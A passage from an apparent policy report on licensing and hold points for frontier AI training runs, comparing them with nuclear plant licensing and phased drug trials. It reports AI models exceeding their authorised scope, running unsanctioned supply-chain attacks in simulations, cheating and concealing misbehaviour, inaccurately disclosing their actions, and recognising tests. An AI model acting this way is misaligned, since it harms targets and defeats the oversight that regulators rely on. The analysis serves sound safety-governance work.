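If every miss has the same cause, all three checks fail together and the chance of missing a dangerous model stays at 20%. Most real cases probably fall in between. For example, if a shared cause defeats all the checks 10% of the time and the remaining misses are independent, all three miss a dangerous model about 10% of the time. Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly lower that figure.

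Three benchmarks may all give low scores because they share a low token cap, which stops the model before it can finish its hardest tasks. Poor fine-tuning of the snapshot could also lower every score, and so could the model's awareness that it is being tested. Evaluators learn more by varying these possible sources of error than by adding benchmarks that share them. For example, one team could use the developer's best setup while another builds its own with a much larger token budget.

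Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why this variety matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations that AISI published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than previous OpenAI models.

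Both results can be correct because the models faced different situations. But a regulator that saw only OpenAI's test would have considered GPT-6 Astra the safer model, and one that saw only AISI's would have concluded the opposite.

### Outside evaluators and records of use

Outside evaluators can bring their own methods and have no model to sell, but their independence depends on the terms of access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

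Anthropic withheld from METR's public report some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An exemption could require developers to give the regulator the full report, even if the public sees a redacted one. The evaluator should also be able to tell the regulator about a problem without the developer's approval.

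Records of incidents and internal use can reveal problems that planned tests miss. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that could detect those problems would probably also detect more serious ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

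A record without alerts is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring works. AISI has begun testing frontier AI companies' internal monitors by trying to defeat them, which could help a regulator judge how much weight to give a lack of alerts. However, the hypothetical run would have few such records on day 74, because few people would have used a partly trained model for ordinary work. The regulator would have to rely on training logs and on the developer's experience with earlier models.

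### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that testing can stop a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision on 28 September 2026, shortly before the planned October launch. The model had exceeded the limits of its tasks and, in some internal tests, had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

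The problem came with an improvement in persistence. Mint reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. An evaluation that measured only task completion could have counted this change as progress.

The case is weaker evidence that tests can support a legal hold point, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, chose the standard and acted on the results voluntarily. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but OpenAI hasn't publicly identified those evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was. The reported faults were also in the model's behaviour, and tests that catch visible misbehaviour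 may still miss a hidden ability.

OpenAI's comparison with an earlier model would still be useful at a hold point. If testers run a snapshot and an older model with the same software, token budget and scoring rules, some of the errors that distort a single score will affect both scores. The comparison won't cancel all of them, because newer models gain more from a larger token budget. If each model only has to be nearly as safe as the one before, small declines can add up over several generations, so the regulator should keep one older model as a fixed reference and retest it alongside each new snapshot.

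## Staged licensing of nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators have better tests than anyone yet has for AI, but they still don't approve a whole project at once. A power reactor takes years to build and can run for decades, and its owner needs further approvals during that time. American rules use all three kinds of end point.

| Permission or limit | What ends it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | A latest completion date | Calendar |
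| Construction under a combined licence | A finding that the plant meets listed criteria | Checkpoint |
| Testing at up to 5% of full power | Permission to go higher | Checkpoint |
| Operating licence | 40 years, unless renewed | Calendar |
| Pressure and temperature limits for the reactor vessel | A set amount of operation | Use |

A reactor holds uranium fuel inside a thick steel vessel. Splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and the heat from this chain reaction makes steam to drive a turbine. The reaction also leaves intensely radioactive by-products in the fuel, and these by-products cause most of the harm in a serious accident. Before fuel arrives, the plant is a building site with almost no radiological danger, so a regulator knows years in advance when the main hazard will begin.

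### The American two-step route

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. On the older route, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant and then obtains an operating licence. The permit states the earliest and latest dates for completing the work. If the company misses the latest date, the permit expires and the company loses all rights under it (eCFR, *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses*). The NRC can't drop this requirement on its own, because Congress put it in statute (US Code, *Construction permits and operating licenses*, 2020).

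The NRC extends the date for a "reasonable period" if the company shows good cause. Accepted causes include floods, strikes, sabotage and development problems that arise because the facility is experimental. If an AI law copied the last cause, developers could easily justify an extension, since almost any problem in a frontier training run could be attributed to its experimental nature.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conversion of construction permit to license; or amendment of license*, the NRC will issue a licence when the company finishes construction as the permit requires, subject to any necessary safety tests, unless someone shows good cause against it. This presumption in the builder's favour is reasonable when a plant built to plan should behave as planned. It would be a poor rule for AI training, because a developer can follow its approved plan exactly and still end up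 with a dangerous model.

Operators then load the fuel, start a chain reaction and test the plant at low power before raising the output in steps. On the two-step route, the NRC often granted a low-power licence first, capped at 5% of full power, and a full-power licence later.

### The combined licence

The newer route puts permission to build and operate in one document, the combined licence. When the NRC issues it, the licence already lists the inspections and tests the plant must pass and the criteria for passing them. Under section 52.103(g) of the federal nuclear rules, the company may not operate the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets those criteria. A plant with several reactor modules may need a separate finding for each.

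The eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* sets out the steps before fuel loading:

- At least 270 days before the planned date, the company notifies the NRC, and it updates its schedule every 30 days after that.
- At least 180 days before, the NRC publishes a notice of intended operation.
- Anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing.

An objector has to present initial evidence that the plant fails a listed criterion and that the failure would endanger the public. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can still let the reactor run in the meantime, provided it has reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected. It should, as far as possible, decide the dispute within 180 days of the notice or by the planned loading date, whichever is later. Missing that deadline doesn't amount to approval, and the reactor can't run without the finding.

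The combined licence also has no latest completion date, because the rule that requires one applies only to construction permits. A company doesn't lose its licence for building slowly, but it still can't operate the plant until the plant meets the licence's acceptance criteria.

These rules were in force in mid-July 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook. Part 53, a newer set of rules meant to suit more kinds of reactor, also contains both end points. *Duration of construction permits*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the latest completion date for a Part 53 plant to be up to 40 years after the permit, which is hardly a constraint. The eCFR text of Part 53 keeps the finding before operation almost word for word.

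### Forty years, and years at full power

An American reactor's operating licence lasts up to 40 years. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* explains that this term was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not technical limits. It adds that engineers may have designed some parts to last 40 years because of the licence term. A term set for non-technical reasons can therefore become a technical limit. AI developers would probably also fit their clusters and training schedules to any number in a pause law, and later cite those plans as a reason to keep that number.

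The starting point of the 40-year term is more useful to copy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of combined license*, the term runs from the date of the NRC's finding or from the start of interim operation, so a slow builder loses no operating time. An exemption's 120 days could likewise run from the date an inspector finds that the cluster is secure and ready, which would also make the start date clear.

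According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal*, owners can renew an operating licence for 20 years at a time. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed changes to almost every stage of licensing, including renewals of 40 years. A plant could then operate for 80 years with one renewal instead of two. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the maximum term of a licence to manufacture reactors from 15 years to 40. Early site permits, which approve a location in advance, would no longer expire.

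The NRC argues for longer renewals on the grounds that most American reactors already run beyond 40 years under approved programmes for managing ageing parts. It expected to publish the final rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). AI developers could not make the same argument for longer exemptions, because no model has a comparable operating record.

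Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force after its expiry date if the holder applied for renewal in good time and the agency hasn't yet decided. The act counts statutory exemptions as licences, so a developer with a 120-day exemption could argue that it may keep training past day 120 until the agency decides on its renewal. If Congress wants a hold point at expiry, the pause law should expressly exclude this rule.

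The vessel ages with use. Neutrons from the chain reaction gradually make its steel brittle, so operators have to keep the pressure and temperature within limits that prevent cracking. Those limits are valid for a stated number of effective full-power years:

**effective full-power years = calendar years × average share of full power**

A plant that averages 80% of full power for 40 years accumulates 32 effective full-power years. At 92%, it reaches that total in less than 35 calendar years, and a year spent shut down adds nothing. The plant's operating licence remains in force after that, but the operator has to justify new pressure and temperature limits before continuing to run the plant.

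Effective full-power years resemble a compute budget because both measure use rather than elapsed time, but nuclear operators can also check the effects of use on physical samples. They place samples of the vessel's steel closer to the fuel than the vessel wall is, where more neutrons hit them, and remove some at intervals for testing. The samples age faster than the wall, so they show its future condition. A small AI model trained in advance with the same method would be a far less reliable guide to a large one.

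### Consents in Britain

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. The licence has no fixed expiry date, and operators normally have to review the whole safety case every ten years. The ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), and some of these let it place hold points. It releases these hold points with a formal document called a consent.

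Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor station under construction in Somerset, shows that a licence alone permits little. The ONR granted the licence in November 2012, but didn't consent to pouring the first concrete with a nuclear safety role until March 2017. It gave permission for the base of the first reactor building in November 2018, according to the ONR's *Hinkley Point C*. The ONR (2017) stressed that the first consent didn't cover the rest of construction and that hold points would continue until operation.

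In July 2023, the ONR told the company that it would need consent to install the first reactor vessel (ONR, 2025). Inspectors examined the 500-tonne vessel's structural integrity, the readiness of the site and its team, and the installation procedure. The ONR announced the consent in *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024).

An American combined licence sets out its acceptance criteria at the start. *Hinkley Point C* (2016) shows that Britain's ONR can add a hold point at any stage of construction or commissioning. The American method gives investors more certainty, but the British one suits AI training better because testers may find an ability during training that nobody thought to list at the start. A regulator could combine the two by fixing the main evaluations in advance and reserving the right to add another, with written reasons, when it finds something new.

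The ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), its guidance for inspectors, explains why the regulator may want control before there is any immediate radiological danger. Once a builder has poured the concrete, switching to a safer layout may be unreasonably expensive, and the builder can use that expense to argue against the change. Early hold points let the regulator raise the issue while the safer layout is still affordable. For the hypothetical run, inspectors should approve the monitoring software, the containment plan and the security of the weights before day 1, since a developer that has to change them on day 74 can fairly object to the disruption.

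The guidance also describes a lighter kind of control that could work for AI developers' voluntary policies. A company can write hold points into its own procedures and let the ONR release them. These arrangements have no statutory force, and the company can update them after consulting the ONR. But if the company ignores an arrangement, or the arrangement proves too weak, the ONR can use its legal powers, and failing to comply is then an offence. No regulator had such powers to enforce Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company has since dropped.

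Britain, like the United States, is trying to license nuclear plants faster. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review that found the nuclear sector too cautious and its safety cases too long and complex. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the ONR and the Environment Agency have told ministers how they will do this. 39 Essex Chambers expects regulators to accept some risks that might now stop an application, though it sees no radical change so far. An AI regulator that asked for safety cases at every hold point could face the same complaint about paperwork, especially if each new case repeated the last.

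### Watts Bar 2, Shoreham and Vogtle 3

In January 1973, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, received a construction permit for Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee. TVA suspended work in 1985 with the reactor far from finished, then decided in 2007 to complete it for an estimated $2.5 billion. Finishing it cost about $4.7 billion. The NRC repeatedly extended the completion date and issued the operating licence in October 2015, almost 43 years after the permit. Commercial operation began a year later.

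The latest completion date never stopped the project, though TVA had to keep explaining the delay. An extension depends on why the work is late, and the main safety review came with the operating licence. If an AI regulator extended an exemption for good cause in the same way, it would be relying on a safety judgement made before the delay. The regulator should therefore have to reassess the risk, as well as the developer's reasons for the delay, before granting an extension.

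**Shoreham** is on Long Island, east of New York City. The Long Island Lighting Company first expected the plant to cost less than $100 million but eventually spent about $5.5 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required workable evacuation plans before a plant could run at full power. In 1983, with the reactor nearly built, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in planning.

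The NRC allowed tests at up to 5% power from July 1985, since these needed no approved evacuation plan. In February 1989 the company agreed with New York State to close the plant. The NRC still granted a full-power licence that April, but the reactor never ran commercially. The state's power authority took over the plant for a nominal $1, and electricity customers paid for much of the loss through their bills. The tests amounted to the equivalent of about two days at full power, but they left a slightly radioactive plant to dismantle. Settling the dispute before anyone loaded fuel would have avoided this.

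Local and state governments, not the federal regulator, blocked the Shoreham plant, over a question that the construction permit had left open and that new rules made decisive. A treaty body that exempted a training run could face the same problem if the host state later refused to let the run finish. Everyone with the power to stop a run should have to state their known objections before it begins, though new evidence may justify others later.

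Vogtle 3, in Georgia, was the first American reactor to be built and started under a combined licence, which the NRC issued in February 2012. The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, had to show that it had met 398 sets of inspections, tests and criteria. It told the NRC on 29 July 2022 that this work was complete, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*, and the NRC found on 3 August that the criteria had been met. Operators began loading fuel that October, and commercial operation started on 31 July 2023.

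The NRC could act quickly because it had reviewed the items as the company submitted them. An AI regulator could do the same for security and monitoring, which inspectors can check while training continues, but it would have to wait until the run stops to review a snapshot that doesn't exist before then.

The combined licence also did not keep the plant on budget or on schedule. Vogtle 3 and 4 together cost more than $30 billion, against about $14 billion in the original plans, and unit 3 entered service about seven years late. Settling the criteria early protects a builder from new design demands, but not from its own construction mistakes.

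### Where a training run differs from a reactor

Both regimes assume that engineers can specify a reactor before they build it. The 398 items at Vogtle compared the finished plant with a known design, mostly by confirming that parts were present and worked. A regulator could write similar criteria for an AI model's network, data and compute, because the developer can specify these in advance. But the developer learns what the model can do only by training it. Tests for dangerous capabilities also have to show that the model lacks them, which is harder than confirming that a pump works.

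Reactor operators can choose how much risk to take during a test by setting the power level. At 5% power, the core produces a twentieth of its full heat and accumulates radioactive by-products more slowly, so a failure is easier to contain. A training run has no comparable control. The hypothetical run reaches 5% of its compute on day 6, but nobody should expect the snapshot to have 5% of the finished model's capabilities, or any one capability at 5% of its final strength. The nearest equivalent to running at low power is to restrict the model's tools and network access, but this can hide abilities.

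An AI model is easier to stop than a nuclear reactor. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and failure to remove that heat destroyed reactors at Fukushima in 2011. A saved model does nothing until someone runs it, but a thief can copy it in full, and the owner may never know. After refusing approval, an AI regulator would therefore need to control who can use and copy the file, whereas a nuclear regulator worries mainly about cooling and waste.

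A greater problem for the analogy is when the hazard appears. Fuel loading is a visible event that comes after construction, so the NRC can make its main finding just before the fuel is loaded. In AI training, the hazard develops as the model is built. An agent can also act on the outside world before training ends, as OpenAI's did in September. Nobody knows in advance on which day of the run the hazard will appear, so a single finding is not enough.

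Nuclear licensing decisions become easier as experience with a design grows. A company can apply for a combined licence with a reactor design that the NRC has already certified. An NRC rule finalised in October 2026 also lets commercial applicants draw on earlier federal authorisations of demonstration reactors. A developer that reused a tested training method at the same scale could similarly argue for fewer evaluations. But frontier developers usually change the method, the scale or both, and the purpose of many runs is to produce capabilities that earlier models lacked.

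Nuclear timetables are also far too slow to copy during a training run. The 270 days' notice before fuel loading is more than twice the length of the hypothetical run. The ONR typically allows three months for a permission, or about 78% of the run. A construction permit holder has up to 60 days to evaluate a possible safety defect, which is about half the run. New American hearing rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, with usual schedules of 12 or 18 months for the larger ones, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). An AI regulator could use periods like these before training starts, but it would have to decide in days or weeks during the run.

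### What a late refusal costs

Shoreham's owners lost billions because the decisive objection came after they had spent nearly all the money. The combined licence reduces that risk by resolving questions about the site and the design before construction. A training exemption can resolve questions about security and monitoring in advance, but not questions about capabilities, so the best protection for investors is to hold the first evaluations before much money has been spent. The table shows how much chip time the developer in the hypothetical run would have bought by each doubling from 10²⁵ FLOP, at the assumed $2 per chip-hour.

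| Compute at refusal | Training day | Chip time already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | $14 million |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 23 | $28 million |
| 4×10²⁵ FLOP | 46 | $56 million |
| 8×10²⁵ FLOP | 93 | $111 million |

If each of these evaluations has a 10% chance of ending the run, the developer has about a 66% chance of finishing and an expected loss from refusal of about $16 million. A single evaluation on day 93 with the same overall chance of refusal would raise the expected loss to $38 million. This comparison assumes that early evaluations can catch some of the problems that would otherwise appear on day 93. If dangerous abilities emerge only near the end, early evaluations save the developer no money.

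Even a refusal on day 93 would be much less damaging than Shoreham's. Nobody could turn a nuclear plant on Long Island into something equally valuable, but a developer would still have the snapshot and chips that it could use or rent out. However, the table leaves out the revenue the developer expected from the model, which could easily exceed $111 million.

Governments can add to the pressure by letting companies invest before they have permission. Under the NRC's July proposal, a company could start building parts of a plant that don't matter for safety as soon as the agency accepts its application for review. A pause on training would also let developers build data centres, and a developer might have spent far more on the cluster than the run would cost by the time it applied for an exemption. The regulator would face an applicant with billions of dollars of idle equipment before the first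 evaluation.

Before the NRC issues a combined licence, it must find the applicant financially qualified, according to the eCFR. The equivalent test for an exemption should be whether the developer could afford to stop. A company that needs the finished model to repay its lenders will fight every refusal, and a government that fears the company's collapse may give in. The regulator could require proof that the developer has enough cash to survive a refusal at the last evaluation, and state in the exemption that passing one evaluation gives no right to pass the next.

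## Phased testing of new drugs

Drug trials are in some ways a closer precedent for AI training than nuclear plants, because nobody knows exactly what a new drug will do in a human body until someone takes it, whereas engineers know what a plant should do before anyone starts it up. Permission to test a drug was also originally called an exemption. American law generally bars companies from shipping a drug that lacks marketing approval. To test one on people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), current to June 2026, an IND exempts the drug from that bar, and the term is still synonymous with "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

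### What each phase has to show

After laboratory and animal tests, human trials generally go through three phases, which can overlap.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What researchers need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body processes the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work against a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects |
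| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what the label should tell doctors |

Phase 1 should produce enough information to design a sound Phase 2 trial, and Phase 3 begins only after preliminary evidence that the drug works. Small early trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, but they miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, the chance of at least one such injury is only about 8% in a trial that gives it to 80 people. The chance is about 95% if 3,000 people take it.

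### Thirty days to object

The FDA doesn't have to approve any of the phases, though popular accounts often describe it approving each in turn. An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency allows, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. One IND can cover several phases. To add a study that its IND doesn't include, such as a Phase 3 trial, the company files the plan with the FDA and gets approval from an institutional review board (an ethics committee). It can start as soon as it has done both, with no second 30-day wait. The same applies to raising the dose or giving the drug for longer.

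The FDA often meets the company at the end of Phase 2 to discuss whether Phase 3 would be safe. Under the eCFR, however, scheduling this meeting is not meant to delay Phase 3, and the agency's comments are only advice unless they come with a clinical hold. So until the company applies to market the drug, the American system largely lets trials proceed unless the FDA objects.

A clinical hold delays a planned trial or suspends one that has begun. In a suspended trial, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. A trial can normally proceed if the FDA doesn't respond in time, but a hold stays in place even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline to answer a company that has responded to all its concerns.

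The FDA explains in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that it designed holds for reviewers who have little time to decide. One commenter wanted the agency to wait until a company had used up its appeals before imposing a hold, except where participants' safety or rights were at stake. The current rules let the FDA impose a hold by telephone, and the company can ask it to reconsider afterwards. An AI regulator with an objection rule would need the same power to act before an appeal. If an appeal took 60 days and training continued meanwhile, the hypothetical run would use another 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, more than half its total.

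The FDA can also put a Phase 1 trial on hold because the application contains too little information to assess the risks, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. An AI regulator would need the same power when test results are inconclusive.

Copying the 30-day rule alone would leave out an important safeguard, the ethics committee's approval of every new study plan. That approval means someone outside the company has agreed to the plan even when the FDA says nothing. AI developers don't need approval from any comparable body before they train a model. If the law let a developer begin post-training as soon as it filed a plan, nobody outside the company would have to read the plan first.

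The government is now trying to get first human trials started sooner. In September, the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot in which its staff will review parts of an application as they arrive, before the formal filing. The agency hopes this will make holds less likely during the 30-day review. Its argument that China and Australia complete such trials much faster is similar to the one AI developers make about foreign rivals. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the pilot leaves the FDA's authority over INDs unchanged, but that the agency's 2027 budget submission proposes a faster alternative to the IND for some Phase 1 trials.

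### Permissions that lapse when nobody uses them

An IND has no fixed term. The FDA may declare it inactive if no participants enter a trial for two years or if every trial under it has been on hold for a year. When the FDA acts on its own initiative, the company gets 30 days to argue against the change. To restart an inactive IND, the company files a new plan and waits up to 30 days, as it would for a first application. The FDA may terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years.

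The European Union requires authorisation before any trial begins. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the authorisation expires in a member state if nobody there has joined the trial within two years of the decision, unless the state grants an extension. The expiry is automatic, whereas the FDA has to choose to act.

European law also contains a kind of objection rule. When a company applies in several countries, one of them leads the scientific assessment. If another country misses its deadline for a decision, the lead country's conclusion counts as that country's decision. A treaty on AI training might divide assessments in the same way, and a state that responded too late could then be treated as having accepted another state's favourable assessment of a training run.

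The European Commission has proposed changes to these rules. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) appears to keep the two-year limit. It would let a trial with a conditional authorisation start before the company meets the conditions, unless the member state requires the trial to wait. An AI regulator that attached conditions to an exemption would likewise need to specify which ones the developer must meet before starting.

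A lapse rule would stop a developer from saving a compute budget until algorithms improve. A two-year limit would be much too long, because if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same budget could by then do what takes nine times as much compute today. After two months the gain would be about 20%. The law should also define what counts as starting. Enrolling one participant is enough to keep a European authorisation from lapsing, and a developer could similarly keep an exemption by running a single training step.

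### Counting events instead of months

Large trials usually have an independent committee that looks at the results partway through and can recommend stopping early. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If the drug does nothing and the committee tests the data five times at evenly spaced points, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

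To control this risk, statisticians track how much of the expected evidence has arrived. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, call this the information fraction:

**information fraction (*t*) = information so far ÷ total information expected**

In a trial that measures survival, information is roughly the number of deaths. If a trial will end after 300 deaths, its halfway look comes at 150 deaths, whenever that happens. A look scheduled for month 12 might come after 90 deaths or 200, depending on how quickly patients joined and how ill they were.

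The committee then spends its permitted error gradually. One common rule is

**α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*/√*t*)**

where α(*t*) is the total chance of a false positive allowed by that point, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For an overall error of 0.05, *z* is 1.96. At 150 deaths, *t* is 0.5, so *z*/√*t* is 2.77 and the rule has spent about 0.0056, or roughly a ninth of the total. The table gives the results for a first look at different points.

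| Deaths at first look | Information fraction | Error spent | Difference needed to stop (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 3.58 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.0056 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.016 | 2.40 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.96 |

The committee couldn't choose among these thresholds just by knowing that it was month 12. Under the rule, the committee has at most a 5% chance of ever declaring that a useless drug has an effect, but the rule doesn't limit the chance of missing a real effect, including a harmful one.

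DeMets and Lan developed this approach after the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo. The trial's monitoring committee scheduled its meetings by calendar date, although its statistical thresholds assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. At the sixth of seven planned meetings, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Later simulations suggested that uneven spacing usually matters little with thresholds of that kind. Adding a meeting was a harder problem, because the original method fixed the number of analyses in advance.

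With a spending rule, the committee can meet whenever it needs to. Another heart trial stopped with less than 10% of its expected events because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful. A committee could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks at the data when a result nears the threshold. At worst that can double the error rate, but DeMets and Lan report that with the most common rules, even deliberate abuse raises it no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

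The method needs an estimate of the total information, but if a trial ends on a fixed date, nobody knows in advance how many deaths there will be. *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* estimates the fraction of the total information from the total time patients have spent in the trial. *Information and information fractions for design and sequential monitoring of clinical trials* (Lan, Reboussin and DeMets, 1994) gives methods for other cases where the total is unknown.

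Capability testing has no good equivalent. By day 58, the hypothetical run has used half its compute, but the regulator doesn't have half the evidence it needs about the finished model. The 10th and 150th deaths in a drug trial provide evidence about the same drug, whereas the snapshots from day 58 and day 116 are different models, and the later one may have abilities the earlier one lacks.

Running more tests on one snapshot gives a more precise score. If a model passes about half of 400 independent tasks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and with 1,600 tasks it falls to 1.25. But more tests reduce only the error that comes from which tasks the testers happened to choose. More puzzles wouldn't have closed the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. No one can say how much testing would be enough in total, so testers can't calculate what fraction of it they have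 completed.

A regulator can still use the warning about repeated looks. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing an evaluation by luck, and the developer may make three independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 49%. The regulator should therefore count failed attempts and ask what has changed before it allows another. Repeated evaluations also make it more likely that a safe run is wrongly stopped. If each evaluation has a 5% chance of stopping a safe run, six independent evaluations would stop it 26% of the time.

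### Waiting long enough to see the harm

In a Phase 1 trial, doctors normally give a small group a low dose, watch for side effects, and then give the next group a higher one. They can also treat one person in a group before the others. Both precautions work only if doctors wait long enough for side effects to appear, as two accidents show.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat immune diseases and leukaemia. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Staff at the trial unit in Northwick Park Hospital started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last began roughly 70 minutes after the first. Each of the six men given the drug developed a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes of his infusion. All six needed intensive care and survived.

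The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount monkeys had tolerated. British regulators found no contamination or dosing error. A government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended that future trials of this kind treat people one at a time and observe each one for a suitable period before treating the next. A gap of a few hours between doses would probably have limited the reaction to one man.

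In January 2016, the French firm Biotrial ran a trial in Rennes of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. On 6 January, six volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. One of them went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose, and the company stopped the trial later that day. The first man died on 17 January, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

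France's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS) criticised Biotrial for not finding out enough about the man's condition before it gave the others another dose. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and another group had taken 20 mg a day for ten days, or 200 mg in all, without anything similar happening. By the evening of 10 January, the men on 50 mg had each taken 250 mg.

Both cases support the lesson that a check has to come after the harm has had time to appear, but Rennes shows how hard that is to follow. A gap of even a day between the first man and the others would not have protected them, because he fell ill on the fifth day. Starting him a week before the others would probably have protected them, but nobody knew in advance that a week was needed. Stopping everyone's doses when he went to hospital would have spared the others their sixth dose, though five may already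 have been enough to injure them.

Waiting alone reveals nothing about an AI model, because a saved snapshot doesn't change during a hold. A harmful behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on a task for a long time or met an unusual situation. If an agent starts breaking its restrictions after 20 hours of work, a one-hour test won't detect this, even if the hold lasts a month. The law should therefore set a minimum amount of observed work as well as the length of the hold. Testers could also follow the drug-trial practice of treating one person first, by running a single contained copy for a while before starting hundreds.

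The other lesson from Rennes is easier to apply. If one copy of a model causes a serious incident, the unscheduled hold should cover every other copy as well as the training run.

### How well the analogy holds

A drug trial has many participants whose bodies differ, and researchers can compare those who took the drug with those who didn't. A training run produces one model, and although testers can run it 3,000 times, every run uses the same weights and may share the same blind spot. Those runs give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm only in situations like the ones tested. However, testers can restore the same snapshot, change one condition and try again, which doctors can't do with a patient.

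Inspectors can measure a training run's compute, as doctors can measure a dose, without knowing what effect it will have. The staff in London knew how much TGN1412 they were giving but had no idea what it would do. A training run is most like the repeated doses in Rennes, because each day's training adds to what came before. But doctors can keep a new drug at a very low dose until they understand it, while the purpose of a frontier run is usually to go beyond the amount of compute whose effects developers understand.

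The analogy is weakest on who could be harmed. The volunteers in London and Rennes had agreed to take part, and the drugs couldn't spread to anyone else. A dangerous model could harm people who had never heard of the training run, and many more of them than took part in it.

American drug law has a stricter rule for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as those who are unconscious. The eCFR text requires a separate IND for a trial that enrols them without consent, and the trial can't begin without the FDA's written authorisation, even if the agency hasn't decided within the 30 days it is supposed to take. The people a model might harm haven't consented either, so drug law supports hold points in AI training more strongly than its usual 30-day rule suggests.

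Finally, a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Patients and doctors may behave differently if they know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so many trials hide this from them. AI testers have a similar problem with models that recognise a test. They could disguise tests by taking tasks from records of ordinary use. This should work reasonably well for checking whether a model stays within its instructions when it writes software, but much less well for biological weapons, because ordinary users rarely ask for help with them and the request itself could reveal the test.

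## Combined limits, and how each measure responds when conditions change

A regulator can put several limits in one exemption. For example, it could let the hypothetical run continue until the developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP or 180 days have passed, whichever comes first. If the run goes as planned, the developer uses up the compute budget on day 116, before the date limit is reached. If the cluster stands idle for months, the exemption ends on day 180 with part of the compute budget unused.

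An exemption that ends only when the developer has reached both limits is very different:

**whichever comes first: end = the earlier of the two limits**

**only when both are reached: end = the later of the two limits**

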